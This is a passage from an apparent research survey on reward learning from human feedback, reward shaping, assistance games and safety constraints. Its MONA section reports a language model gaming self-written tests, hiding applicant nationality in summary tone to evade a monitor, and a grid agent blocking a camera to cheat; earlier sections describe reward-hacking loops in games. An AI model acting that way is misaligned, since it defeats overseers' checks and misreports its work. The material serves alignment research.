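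Knox and colleagues prove that an exact optimal advantage is a safe reward in general. In every state, the best action gives 0 and the others give less, so for any discount, an agent gets the highest possible return, 0, only by choosing a best action every time. Shaping the task reward with the true value as the potential also produces the optimal advantage. The shaped rewards of 0, 0 and −1.9 in the A and B example were optimal advantages.

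But a learned advantage will contain errors, and some are hard to detect. Adding the same number to every reward raises the totals for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so comparing the clips cannot reveal the change. On Klassen's row of positions, a step right has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step left from the second position has one of −2. If the program learns 1.5 and −0.5 instead, it fits the data equally well, but stepping from the first position to the second and back earns a total of 1 each time. Without a discount, the best policy never reaches the goal.

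To test how much such errors matter, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grids, with simulated people. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two did equally well in all but 75 trials. In 73 of those, the highest total advantage from any loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. If that total is positive, an agent that uses the advantages as reward will never finish, and if it is negative, the agent will finish even when it should carry on.

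One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0. A simpler remedy is to choose the action with the highest learned advantage and never sum the advantages, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which action ranks highest.

Knox and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training already does something like this. It treats each reply as a separate problem and optimizes for the highest score on that reply, without adding up scores over the conversation. If so, the training works even though its designers mistook an advantage for a reward. Adding up the same scores over many replies could bring back the problem with loops.

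People who give rewards and punishments directly, instead of comparing clips, also seem to judge the quality of actions. According to Marklund and colleagues, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) found that people often based their feedback on how good an action was compared with the best one available, not on its immediate reward. It also showed that an agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward can have an incentive to stay in states that earn nothing. Ho and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

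Praise probably makes loops more likely, because a teacher says "good" when the agent takes the correct action, while an exact advantage would give that action 0. An agent that adds up this praise can gain by going back and forth, as it could with the bonus for steps to the right, unless the teacher punishes each step back just as strongly.

### Boats and ladders

Designers had seen agents collect rewards for means, as with the circling bicycle, long before they had a theory of conflation. Amodei and Clark described a later case in OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players get points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

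DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. This explanation is incomplete because the points also left out the real goal, which was to finish. Turning the points into a potential would have made circling worthless, but the agent would still have had no reason to finish unless the designers had also added a reward for finishing.

The best-known case with a learned reward comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of expert play and a reward learned from comparisons of clips, without showing the agents the score. They then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents' learned reward rose as their real score fell, and they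 did much worse than agents trained while the reward was still being updated.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They note that both of their conditions hold, because the agent can stay on the ladder for any length of time but can't return to the goal, since the game ends when the player completes the level. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch them.

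Human foresight is a less certain cause of these failures. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips using the true score, so its answers did not depend on what might happen later. The frozen rewards seem to come from these runs. Some runs also automatically ranked clips from the expert recordings above clips of the agent's first attempts, whatever happened in them. This ranking may have attached reward to the ladder.

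Experiments with human labels give more direct evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told people comparing clips to judge only the outcome they could see. People nevertheless favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the learned reward contained what the paper calls "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour. Agents trained on people's labels did clearly worse than those trained on a program's labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beamrider. Montezuma's Revenge had other problems too, since people penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and small labelling errors did a lot of damage.

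Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the learned reward. If people keep comparing new clips during training, they can mark down an agent that is stuck on a ladder, which changes the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues object to relying on such repairs because the agent may start pursuing another subgoal after one is fixed. Somebody also has to notice each failure, and it is easier to notice that a video game agent is stuck on a ladder than that a therapist is failing patients who are making a little progress.

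### Learning beliefs and goals separately

Marklund and Van Roy want to prevent the mistake at its source. Their program learns two functions from the same choices: a reward r, which represents the person's goals, and a value V, which represents what the person expects to happen next. The score of a clip is

r(first step) + … + r(last step) + V(final state).

The agent then trains on r alone. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state are especially useful for separating r from V, because V is the same for both clips and any preference must come from r.

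The person's expectations do not have to be correct. Suppose somebody wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. They may prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. A program that uses the real layout and treats the choice as a correct judgement of advantage will infer a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's program can instead attribute the choice to a high V on the left and leave r unchanged.

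If r and V together reproduce all of a person's choices between clips, then r provably represents the person's real preferences, under two assumptions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences over complete futures. Second, the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future can be wrong, but the starting state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

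This table summarises what Marklund and Van Roy conclude about different combinations of people and programs. It shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals, given unlimited data:

| How the person scores a clip | Program assumes rewards only | Program assumes advantages | Program learns r and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantages of the actions | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
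| Rewards plus expected future | No | No | Yes |

Learning both functions is never worse than the alternatives in this table. When people look only at the rewards in a clip, the program can learn that V is 0.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 labels for an Atari game.

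An error of 0.1 could still be much too large. In the three-state example, rewards range from −1 to 100, and raising the halfway state's reward by 2, an error of about 0.02 on the same scale, is enough to make the worst policy look best. Marklund and Van Roy also found that learning slowed a lot when they multiplied the values by 2, 4 or 8. The method may therefore need the most data where values are large compared with the rewards that need correcting, as in the halfway state. Choosing clips that end in the same state sped up learning, and helped most when the values were large.

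The learned V could be useful because it contains the person's advice about means, and a designer could give it to the agent as a potential. If the person was wrong about the walls, the agent might explore the wrong corners for a while, but its best policy would stay the same.

The tests used simulated people who followed the model exactly, and real people may not. Van Roy adds that a program may lack information about what people's rewards depend on, because people may keep track of features of a situation that the program's states leave out. In the 2026 version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues still say that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and they leave to future work the question of how often conflating the two causes failures in real environments.

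## When should human feedback revise the goal itself?

Potential-based shaping and PIES both protect the task reward R from the other signals an agent receives in training, even when R is wrong. Suppose a designer forgot to include a penalty in R for trampling a flower bed, and the owner tells the robot to keep off it. PIES gradually reduces the influence of that advice to zero, so the robot goes back to trampling the flowers.

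*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that such gaps are normal, because what a designer wants is "too complex to codify exactly" and a written reward only approximates it. If so, some feedback has to change what the agent tries to achieve. But a hint about the quickest route should not change the goal, so the agent must work out how much feedback reveals about the goal.

### The written reward as evidence

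*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its written reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to drive to a target and prefer dirt to grass, and she writes a reward with only those two terrains in mind. The robot later encounters lava, to which she never assigned a reward. If it takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight in.

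Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect the robot to be used. The probability of a written reward, given the true one, is proportional to

exp(β × the true return of the behaviour it produces in training).

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

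In a simple numerical example, the robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. It meets red ground that it never saw in training. One hypothesis is that crossing the red ground carries no extra penalty, and the other is that it carries a penalty of 20.

| Route | If red ground is harmless | If it costs 20 | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: four steps, across the red ground | 6 | −14 | −4 | −14 |
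| Long: eight steps, around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each hypothesis has a probability of one half before we look at the written reward. The training world had no red ground, so the behaviour that the reward produced there earns the same return under both hypotheses. The evidence is therefore equally likely under either one, and each probability stays at one half, even after a thousand more tests on dirt and grass.

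A literal robot takes the short route because the written reward has no penalty for red ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst case. With ten draws, the chance that all ten treat red ground as harmless is 1 in 1,024, so the robot nearly always goes around. A robot that planned on the average would also go around here, but it would cross if the penalty for crossing were only 6, because the short route would then be worth 3 on average and 0 at worst.

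Worst-case planning can go wrong when the hypotheses don't share a common zero point. Adding 30 to the return of both routes under the second hypothesis doesn't change which route has the higher return under it. But the worst case is now 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, and the best in their tests was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training.

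The tests used grids whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with 5% lava in the test maps. A robot using the method avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each kind of ground. The method also helped when the robot saw only 50 raw numbers per square and the designer had fitted a reward to samples of familiar ground. Both this robot and the one that took its reward literally did worse when the designer first used a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

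In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but now one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The CoinRun agent faced a similar ambiguity but ran to the wall.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expected robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

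### What one correction adds

Suppose the red ground is harmless clay. The cautious robot sets off on the long route, and the designer pushes it back towards the short one. The robot can learn from this push using the formula for choices between clips, 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much better the chosen option is and β now measures how reliably the person chooses.

Take β = 0.25, which describes a rather clumsy person. If the ground is harmless, the short route is better by 4, and the designer pushes the robot towards it with a probability of 73%. If crossing costs 20, the short route is worse by 16, and the probability is 1.8%. Starting from even odds, the probability that the ground is harmless becomes

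0.731 / (0.731 + 0.018), or about 97.6%.

A robot that plans on the average now values the short route at about 5.5 and takes it. One that draws ten samples still takes the detour about 22% of the time, because drawing the bad hypothesis even once is enough to keep it off the short route.

A push in the other direction gives the robot less evidence. If it is heading for the red ground and the designer pushes it away, the probability of harm rises from 50% to only 78.5%. A clumsy person might well do this on harmless ground, where the penalty for the mistake is just 4.

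### Commands, praise and the off switch

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended this kind of calculation to many sorts of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The calculation requires specifying what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | What else the person could have done | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two clips | Picked the other clip | This clip has the higher return |
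| Pushing the robot | Pushed it differently | The path after this push beats the paths after other pushes |
| Switching it off | Left it running | Stopping here beats what the robot was about to do |
| Giving a command | Given another command | Behaviour that fits this command is better on average |
| Punishing it | Praised it | The robot did worse than the person expected |
| Writing a reward | Written another reward | The behaviour it produces in training is good |

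Switching a robot off can change how it behaves later as well as stop it for the day. Suppose the robot is heading for the red ground and standing still is worth 0. With β = 0.25, being switched off raises the robot's estimate of the probability that red ground is harmful from 50% to 84%, so it should be warier of red ground tomorrow. This is stronger evidence than a push onto the long route, because if the ground is harmless, switching the robot off loses 6, while the push loses 4.

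What else the person could have said matters most when the feedback is language. A robot that stands still obeys the command "Do not go into the water". But Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot should infer that it still has a job to do.

The robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities if they are independent given the goal. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the robot learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. For example, if someone switches the robot off when they could have pushed it, perhaps no small change of route would have been good enough.

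All of this assumes that people choose only by the reward of the behaviour they are shown. If they also consider what that behaviour is likely to lead to, the robot can mistake means for ends, as programs that learn from clips do.

### Does the goal change, or only the estimate?

Assistance games build this uncertainty into the task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a game in which a person and an assistant share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start. The assistant tries to maximise the expected return, using the person's actions as evidence about θ.

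One test of this approach used the building game Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out which of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses a person has in mind. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A simulated person took 200 actions to complete 71% of the house alone, and 158 actions to complete 80% with the assistant. A standard learning algorithm gave almost no help, apparently because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. In a study with real people, participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

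In one case the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke a single block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. An agent that had only received a bonus for breaking that block would have had no reason to remove the rest.

The robot on the red ground makes it easier to tell whether the assistant's final goal changed. If p is the probability that crossing carries a penalty of 20, a robot that plans using the average penalty crosses whenever 6 − 20p is above 2, which means whenever p is below 20%. One push lowers p from 50% to 2.4% and the average penalty for crossing from 10 to about 0.5.

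*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) lets the robot's action depend on its beliefs as well as on the physical state. The best policy is then to cross when p is below 20%, both before and after the push. It seems to change if a state is just the robot's position. The goal was always to do what the designer wants, though it seems to have changed if we look only at the average rewards. The penalty for red ground was something to find out, like the position of a wall.

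This is a revised estimate of the goal rather than a revised goal. The rejected hypothesis keeps a probability of 2.4%, which later evidence can raise. If the designer had overwritten the reward for red ground with a 0, the robot would have no record that this value was ever in doubt.

Revising estimates isn't always enough, though. If every hypothesis gives flowers a weight of zero, no amount of feedback will make the robot protect them, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs something close to the true reward among its hypotheses. If it's missing, somebody has to add it, which changes the goal. The goal also has to change if the robot gets a new owner and should no longer be estimating what the designer wants.

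There may also be no θ to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If someone's values have no common scale, the game can't represent them. This hardly matters for a Minecraft house, but it might for an assistant advising somebody whether to move abroad or stay near their parents. People may also still be finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person, and warns that methods can fail if they treat every choice as a settled preference.

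Even with a sound θ, the mathematics describes an ideal assistant. A trained network might instead learn to follow pushes without estimating what anyone wants, much as the agent with the expert partner learned to follow its partner.

### Approval that is meant to change the objective

In *MONA*, an overseer's approval becomes part of the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, wanted to stop agents from learning plans that score well but that nobody understands well enough to check. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

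reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick now to get more reward later.

If the overseer judges perfectly, this does not change the best behaviour. In state B of the earlier example, each action scores its true Q-value if the approval is the discounted value of the next state, so the agent finishes. A MONA agent never adds these scores up, so it can't gain from a loop as it could if values were a plain bonus. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ideal approval always gives an optimal policy, and that approval based on an expert's expected return gives a policy at least as good as the expert's.

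Real overseers don't know the true values. When an overseer's judgement of a plan conflicts with the measured reward, the agent is supposed to follow the overseer and give up reward. In that sense, the method deliberately changes the objective.

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and earned reward for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

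In the second experiment, the model's task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA, the score levelled off at about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

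Both methods received the same rewards in these two experiments, so the improvement came from ignoring later rewards and not from better feedback.

The third experiment was a grid where an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the released data and adds a test with learned approval:

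| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the second row shows what good approval can achieve, but not whether anyone could supply it. In the third row, a program had to learn what to approve of, and the agent was safe mainly because it did very little. However, the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might help.

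MONA breaks Knox's rule about measuring outcomes. The rule makes sense when the designer can trust the measurement, but in the programming experiment the agent wrote the tests that measured its own success. Farquhar and colleagues also found that cheating came back when approval depended on outcomes. When they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval on the result, the agent again learned to communicate nationality without the monitor noticing.

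Agents trained with MONA will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers or choosing an action to impress the overseer.

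### When the model of the person is wrong

The calculation with the push depended on β, which somebody has to choose. If the robot assumes a more reliable person, with β = 1, a push towards the short route cuts the probability of harm to about one in nine million. If the designer has mistaken lava for clay, the robot will drive into the lava, almost certain that it is harmless.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model of a person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also constructed small biases in behaviour that make the reward error arbitrarily large, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But they found reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model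 error, so that better models of people give better rewards. The two results are compatible, and how often real people meet those assumptions is an open question.

A partial remedy is for the robot to allow for feedback that has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose it assumes that 5% of pushes are accidents, equally likely in either direction. With β = 1, one push towards the red ground then leaves a 2.5% probability of harm instead of one in nine million. But if a designer pushes five times because of the same mistake about the ground, the five pushes are hardly more informative than one, and a robot that treats them as independent will become overconfident again.

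### When the feedback is mistaken

An agent can usually correct a mistaken hint about means easily, by trying it and seeing how much task reward it earns. It can't check a mistaken lesson about the goal this way, because if feedback convinces it that flowers don't matter, trampling them will never produce a low reward.

That is a good reason to demand more evidence before changing a goal than before trying a route, but a weaker argument against learning goals from feedback at all, because R came from a fallible person too. Later feedback can also correct a mistaken estimate. With β = 0.25, a mistaken push leaves the probability of harm at 2.4%, and two pushes in the other direction raise it to about 25%, enough to make a robot that plans using the average go around. The robot can only receive those later pushes if it survives its first crossing, so it should ask before acting when a mistake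 would be irreversible.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a bad enough model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. A designer can test for this by comparing the two rewards in situations where the right behaviour is already clear.

### Hint, preference or prohibition?

An owner who tells a robot to "keep off the grass" could mean that wet grass is slow to cross, that they value the lawn, or that the robot must never go there. On a wet day, the robot would take the same route under all three meanings, so obeying the instruction doesn't show which one the owner meant.

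The owner's sentence could be a hint about speed, a preference or a prohibition, and these readings lead to different actions on a dry day, when crossing the lawn is quicker. Suppose the lawn is worth 4 to an owner who values it. If crossing saves 2, the robot should cross only if the sentence was a hint. If crossing saves 5, the robot should also cross if the sentence was a preference, and only a prohibition keeps it off. An owner who stops the robot when crossing saves 2 has shown that the sentence was more than a hint.

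The owner's wording also helps. An owner who only wanted to save the robot time could have said "the grass is slow today", and Jeon and colleagues' method accounts for such alternatives. If the wording leaves doubt, the robot can ask whether the owner would still object if crossing the grass were quicker.

Telling a preference from a prohibition is harder. If the owner stops the robot when crossing the lawn would save 5, the owner may value the lawn at more than 5, and a large enough penalty for crossing explains any finite number of corrections as well as a ban does. For safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, Jeon and colleagues suggest that designers might need to set some limits in advance on what the system can learn from its users.

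## Should a safety penalty change the goal?

A common way to limit an agent is to penalise it for doing harm. Whether the penalty should change the agent's best behaviour depends on whether the task reward already counts the harm.

Suppose a robot can cross a room by two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but breaks a vase. The slow route earns 9 and leaves the vase alone. Rewards are not discounted over time.

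Now suppose the owner inspects the room at the end of the episode and deducts 5 for a broken vase. The fast route is then worth 5 under the task reward, but the robot may not receive the deduction until long after the accident. The designer can penalize the robot sooner by giving every state with a broken vase a potential of −5. The robot then loses 5 when it breaks the vase and gets 5 back at the end, where the potential has to be zero. The fast route is still worth 5, so this earlier penalty is a hint that doesn't change the robot's goal.

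Adding a plain penalty of 5 instead would count the vase twice. That does no harm here, but if the fast route earned 16 before the deduction, it would be worth 11 and the robot should take it. Counting the vase twice would lower its value to 6.

If the owner never inspects the room, the task reward leaves out the vase altogether:

| Training reward | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 10 | 9 |
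| Potential of −5 while the vase is broken | 10 − 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 |
| Plain penalty of 5 for breaking the vase | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9 |

The potential now doesn't protect the vase, because the robot gets the 5 back at the end. Any plain penalty above 1 makes the slow route best. When the task reward omits a harm that the optimal policy causes, a penalty has to change that policy to prevent the harm.

If the designer forgot to reset the potential at the end, the robot would never get its 5 back, and the vase would be protected by accident. The same mistake made an agent choose the worse exit in Grześ's example.

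### How large does the penalty have to be?

For the vase the answer is anything above 1, but in a larger task nobody knows the figure in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives one for an agent that gets stuck once it enters an unsafe state and receives −C at every step from then on. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, the agent collects the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and −C forever after. An agent that stays safe gets at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions are always better if

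C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalty C has to be above about 1.9 if the crash comes within 10 steps, and above about 193 if it can take 50. The penalty has to be larger for a later crash because discounting reduces that crash's effect on the agent's total return.

Setting an enormous penalty to be on the safe side slows learning, so *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the mildest penalty that still works. It defines the "Minmax penalty" as the highest reward for unsafe states at which the optimal policies still minimize the probability of reaching such states, whatever the task. This penalty depends on how well the agent can control where it goes and how long it takes to move between states. The method estimates the penalty while the agent learns the task.

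### Setting a limit instead of a price

These calculations apply to harms the agent should avoid whenever it can. But an owner with cheap vases might accept a breakage on a quarter of trips. The robot does best within that limit by taking the fast route 25% of the time, which earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9 = 9.25 on average.

No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is below 1, the robot always takes the fast route, and if it is above 1, the robot always takes the slow route. At exactly 1, both routes are worth 9, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including the one the owner wants.

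A constrained decision process states the limit directly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, one of which the agent maximises while the others restrict its policies. The usual way to solve one is the Lagrangian method, which puts an adjustable price λ, the multiplier, on breaking the limit. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, the Lagrangian is

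9 + p − λ(p − 0.25).

For each λ, the robot chooses p to make this as large as possible. The maximum is 10 when λ is 0, 9.25 when λ is 1 and 9.5 when λ is 2. The lowest maximum over all values of λ is 9.25, which is what the best policy within the limit earns. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that these two figures match for constrained reinforcement learning in general. But the match doesn't determine which policy the robot should follow, since all its policies tie at λ = 1.

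In practice, an algorithm adjusts λ after each batch of trips by adding η × (breakage rate − 0.25), where η is a step size, and never lets λ fall below 0. With η = 0.1, a batch of fast trips raises λ by 0.075 and a batch of slow ones lowers it by 0.025. Starting from λ = 0, the robot breaks a vase on every trip for 14 batches, until λ reaches 1.05. From then on, it makes one fast batch for every three slow ones, so its breakage rate settles at 25%. However, if you stop the algorithm at any point and keep the current policy, the robot will break a vase on every trip or on none.

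Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same problem with an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weights on the three rewards produce this behaviour. They solved the problem by making the multipliers part of the state. The agent learns what to do for every value of the multipliers, which keep updating after training to track how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. In a larger simulation with four regions, the agent met every requirement in all 100 runs. Like the robot on the red ground, it changes its behaviour without changing its goal.

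The vase robot could also toss a weighted coin at the fork. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. But it is hard to teach the robot the right odds with a reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be written with a reward function that stays the same over time.

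### What each form lets the agent trade away

A designer can also rank the objectives lexicographically, so that each objective matters only for choosing among options that tie on all higher-ranked ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives algorithms for this that keep the convergence guarantees of the ordinary methods they build on.

Putting the task first wouldn't protect the vase, because the two routes don't earn the same task reward. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, therefore allow some slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce harm. Their algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids the harm completely. It solves the task once as usual and once with every harmful action disabled, then takes the difference in task reward. For the vase, that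 is 10 − 9 = 1.

Raising the prize for the fast route from 10 to 20 shows how the options differ. The last row assumes that the robot has to settle on one route:

| Signal | Fast route earns 10 | Fast route earns 20 | What the robot can trade away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty of 5 | Slow | Fast | Any vase, for a gain of more than 5 |
| At most 25% breakages | Fast on 25% of trips | Fast on 25% of trips | Vases up to the limit |
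| Safety first | Slow | Slow | Any amount of task reward |
| Task first, with a slack of 1 | Slow | Fast | At most 1 of task reward |

As with the penalty for falling over in the bicycle example, a plain penalty suits a preference but not a prohibition. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that using fixed penalties for requirements meant to be non-negotiable also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Raising the permitted breakage rate visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty from 5 to 3 looks like routine tuning even though it may relax the requirement just as much.

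The limit also has a weakness, because the robot has no reason to break fewer vases than the limit allows. An owner who wants fewer broken still needs a penalty for breakages within the limit.

Potentials are still useful when there are several objectives. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto front unchanged. The Pareto front is the set of best compromises, where doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. In the vase example, every mixture of the two routes is on it. A designer could therefore give the robot an early warning near the vase, as a potential on the count of breakages, and still use the limit to set how many breakages are acceptable.

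### Constrained training in practice

Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard it is to hit a target with a fixed penalty, using supervised learning instead of agents. In one task, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Every fixed penalty they tried either fell short of this requirement or overshot it and lost accuracy. The Lagrangian method reached the target across step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. In another example, getting a network to use only half its parameters took seven full training runs with fixed penalties, while a constrained method can do it in one.

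Penalty strengths also transfer badly between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty at multipliers up to 1 in DarkRoom, a simple navigation task, up to 10 in two other environments, and up to 30 in the remaining two. A multiplier of 10 would therefore be tolerable in four of the environments but too strong in DarkRoom. When the multiplier could adapt, it rose to between a quarter and just under half of its upper bound, usually within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined.

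An adaptive multiplier can swing back and forth, as it did with the vases. The simplest Lagrangian update reacts only to the accumulated violations, so it tends to overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer on one small test problem by making the multiplier react to the current violation as well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports smaller oscillations and better results than earlier Lagrangian methods, but only in simulation.

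A constraint doesn't guarantee compliance outside training either. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and break it on new data.

### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods work only if the designer thought of the vase in advance. A real room also contains lamps, cables and cats, and a designer can't write a penalty for everything. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of how much an agent disrupts its surroundings.

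Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast the vase with an omelette. A robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid both, so they use a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; baseline).

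Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the baseline is a state to compare it with. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and d measures how many options the agent has lost:

d = the average, over all states x, of max(reach of x from the baseline − reach of x from s′, 0).

In the simplest version, the reach of x is 1 if the agent can still get to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has ten positions and one vase, which is either intact or broken, making 20 states. With the vase intact, the agent can reach all 20. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only ten, so d is 0.5. The slow route earns the agent 1 less task reward, so it will protect the vase if β is above 2.

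Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking the first makes 20 of them unreachable and adds 0.5β, and breaking the second makes another ten unreachable and adds 0.25β. After the first few breakages, the robot therefore has little reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, which might correct this.

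The choice of baseline matters as well. In their experiments, some choices gave the agent a reason to do something odd:

| Baseline | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | Took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it |
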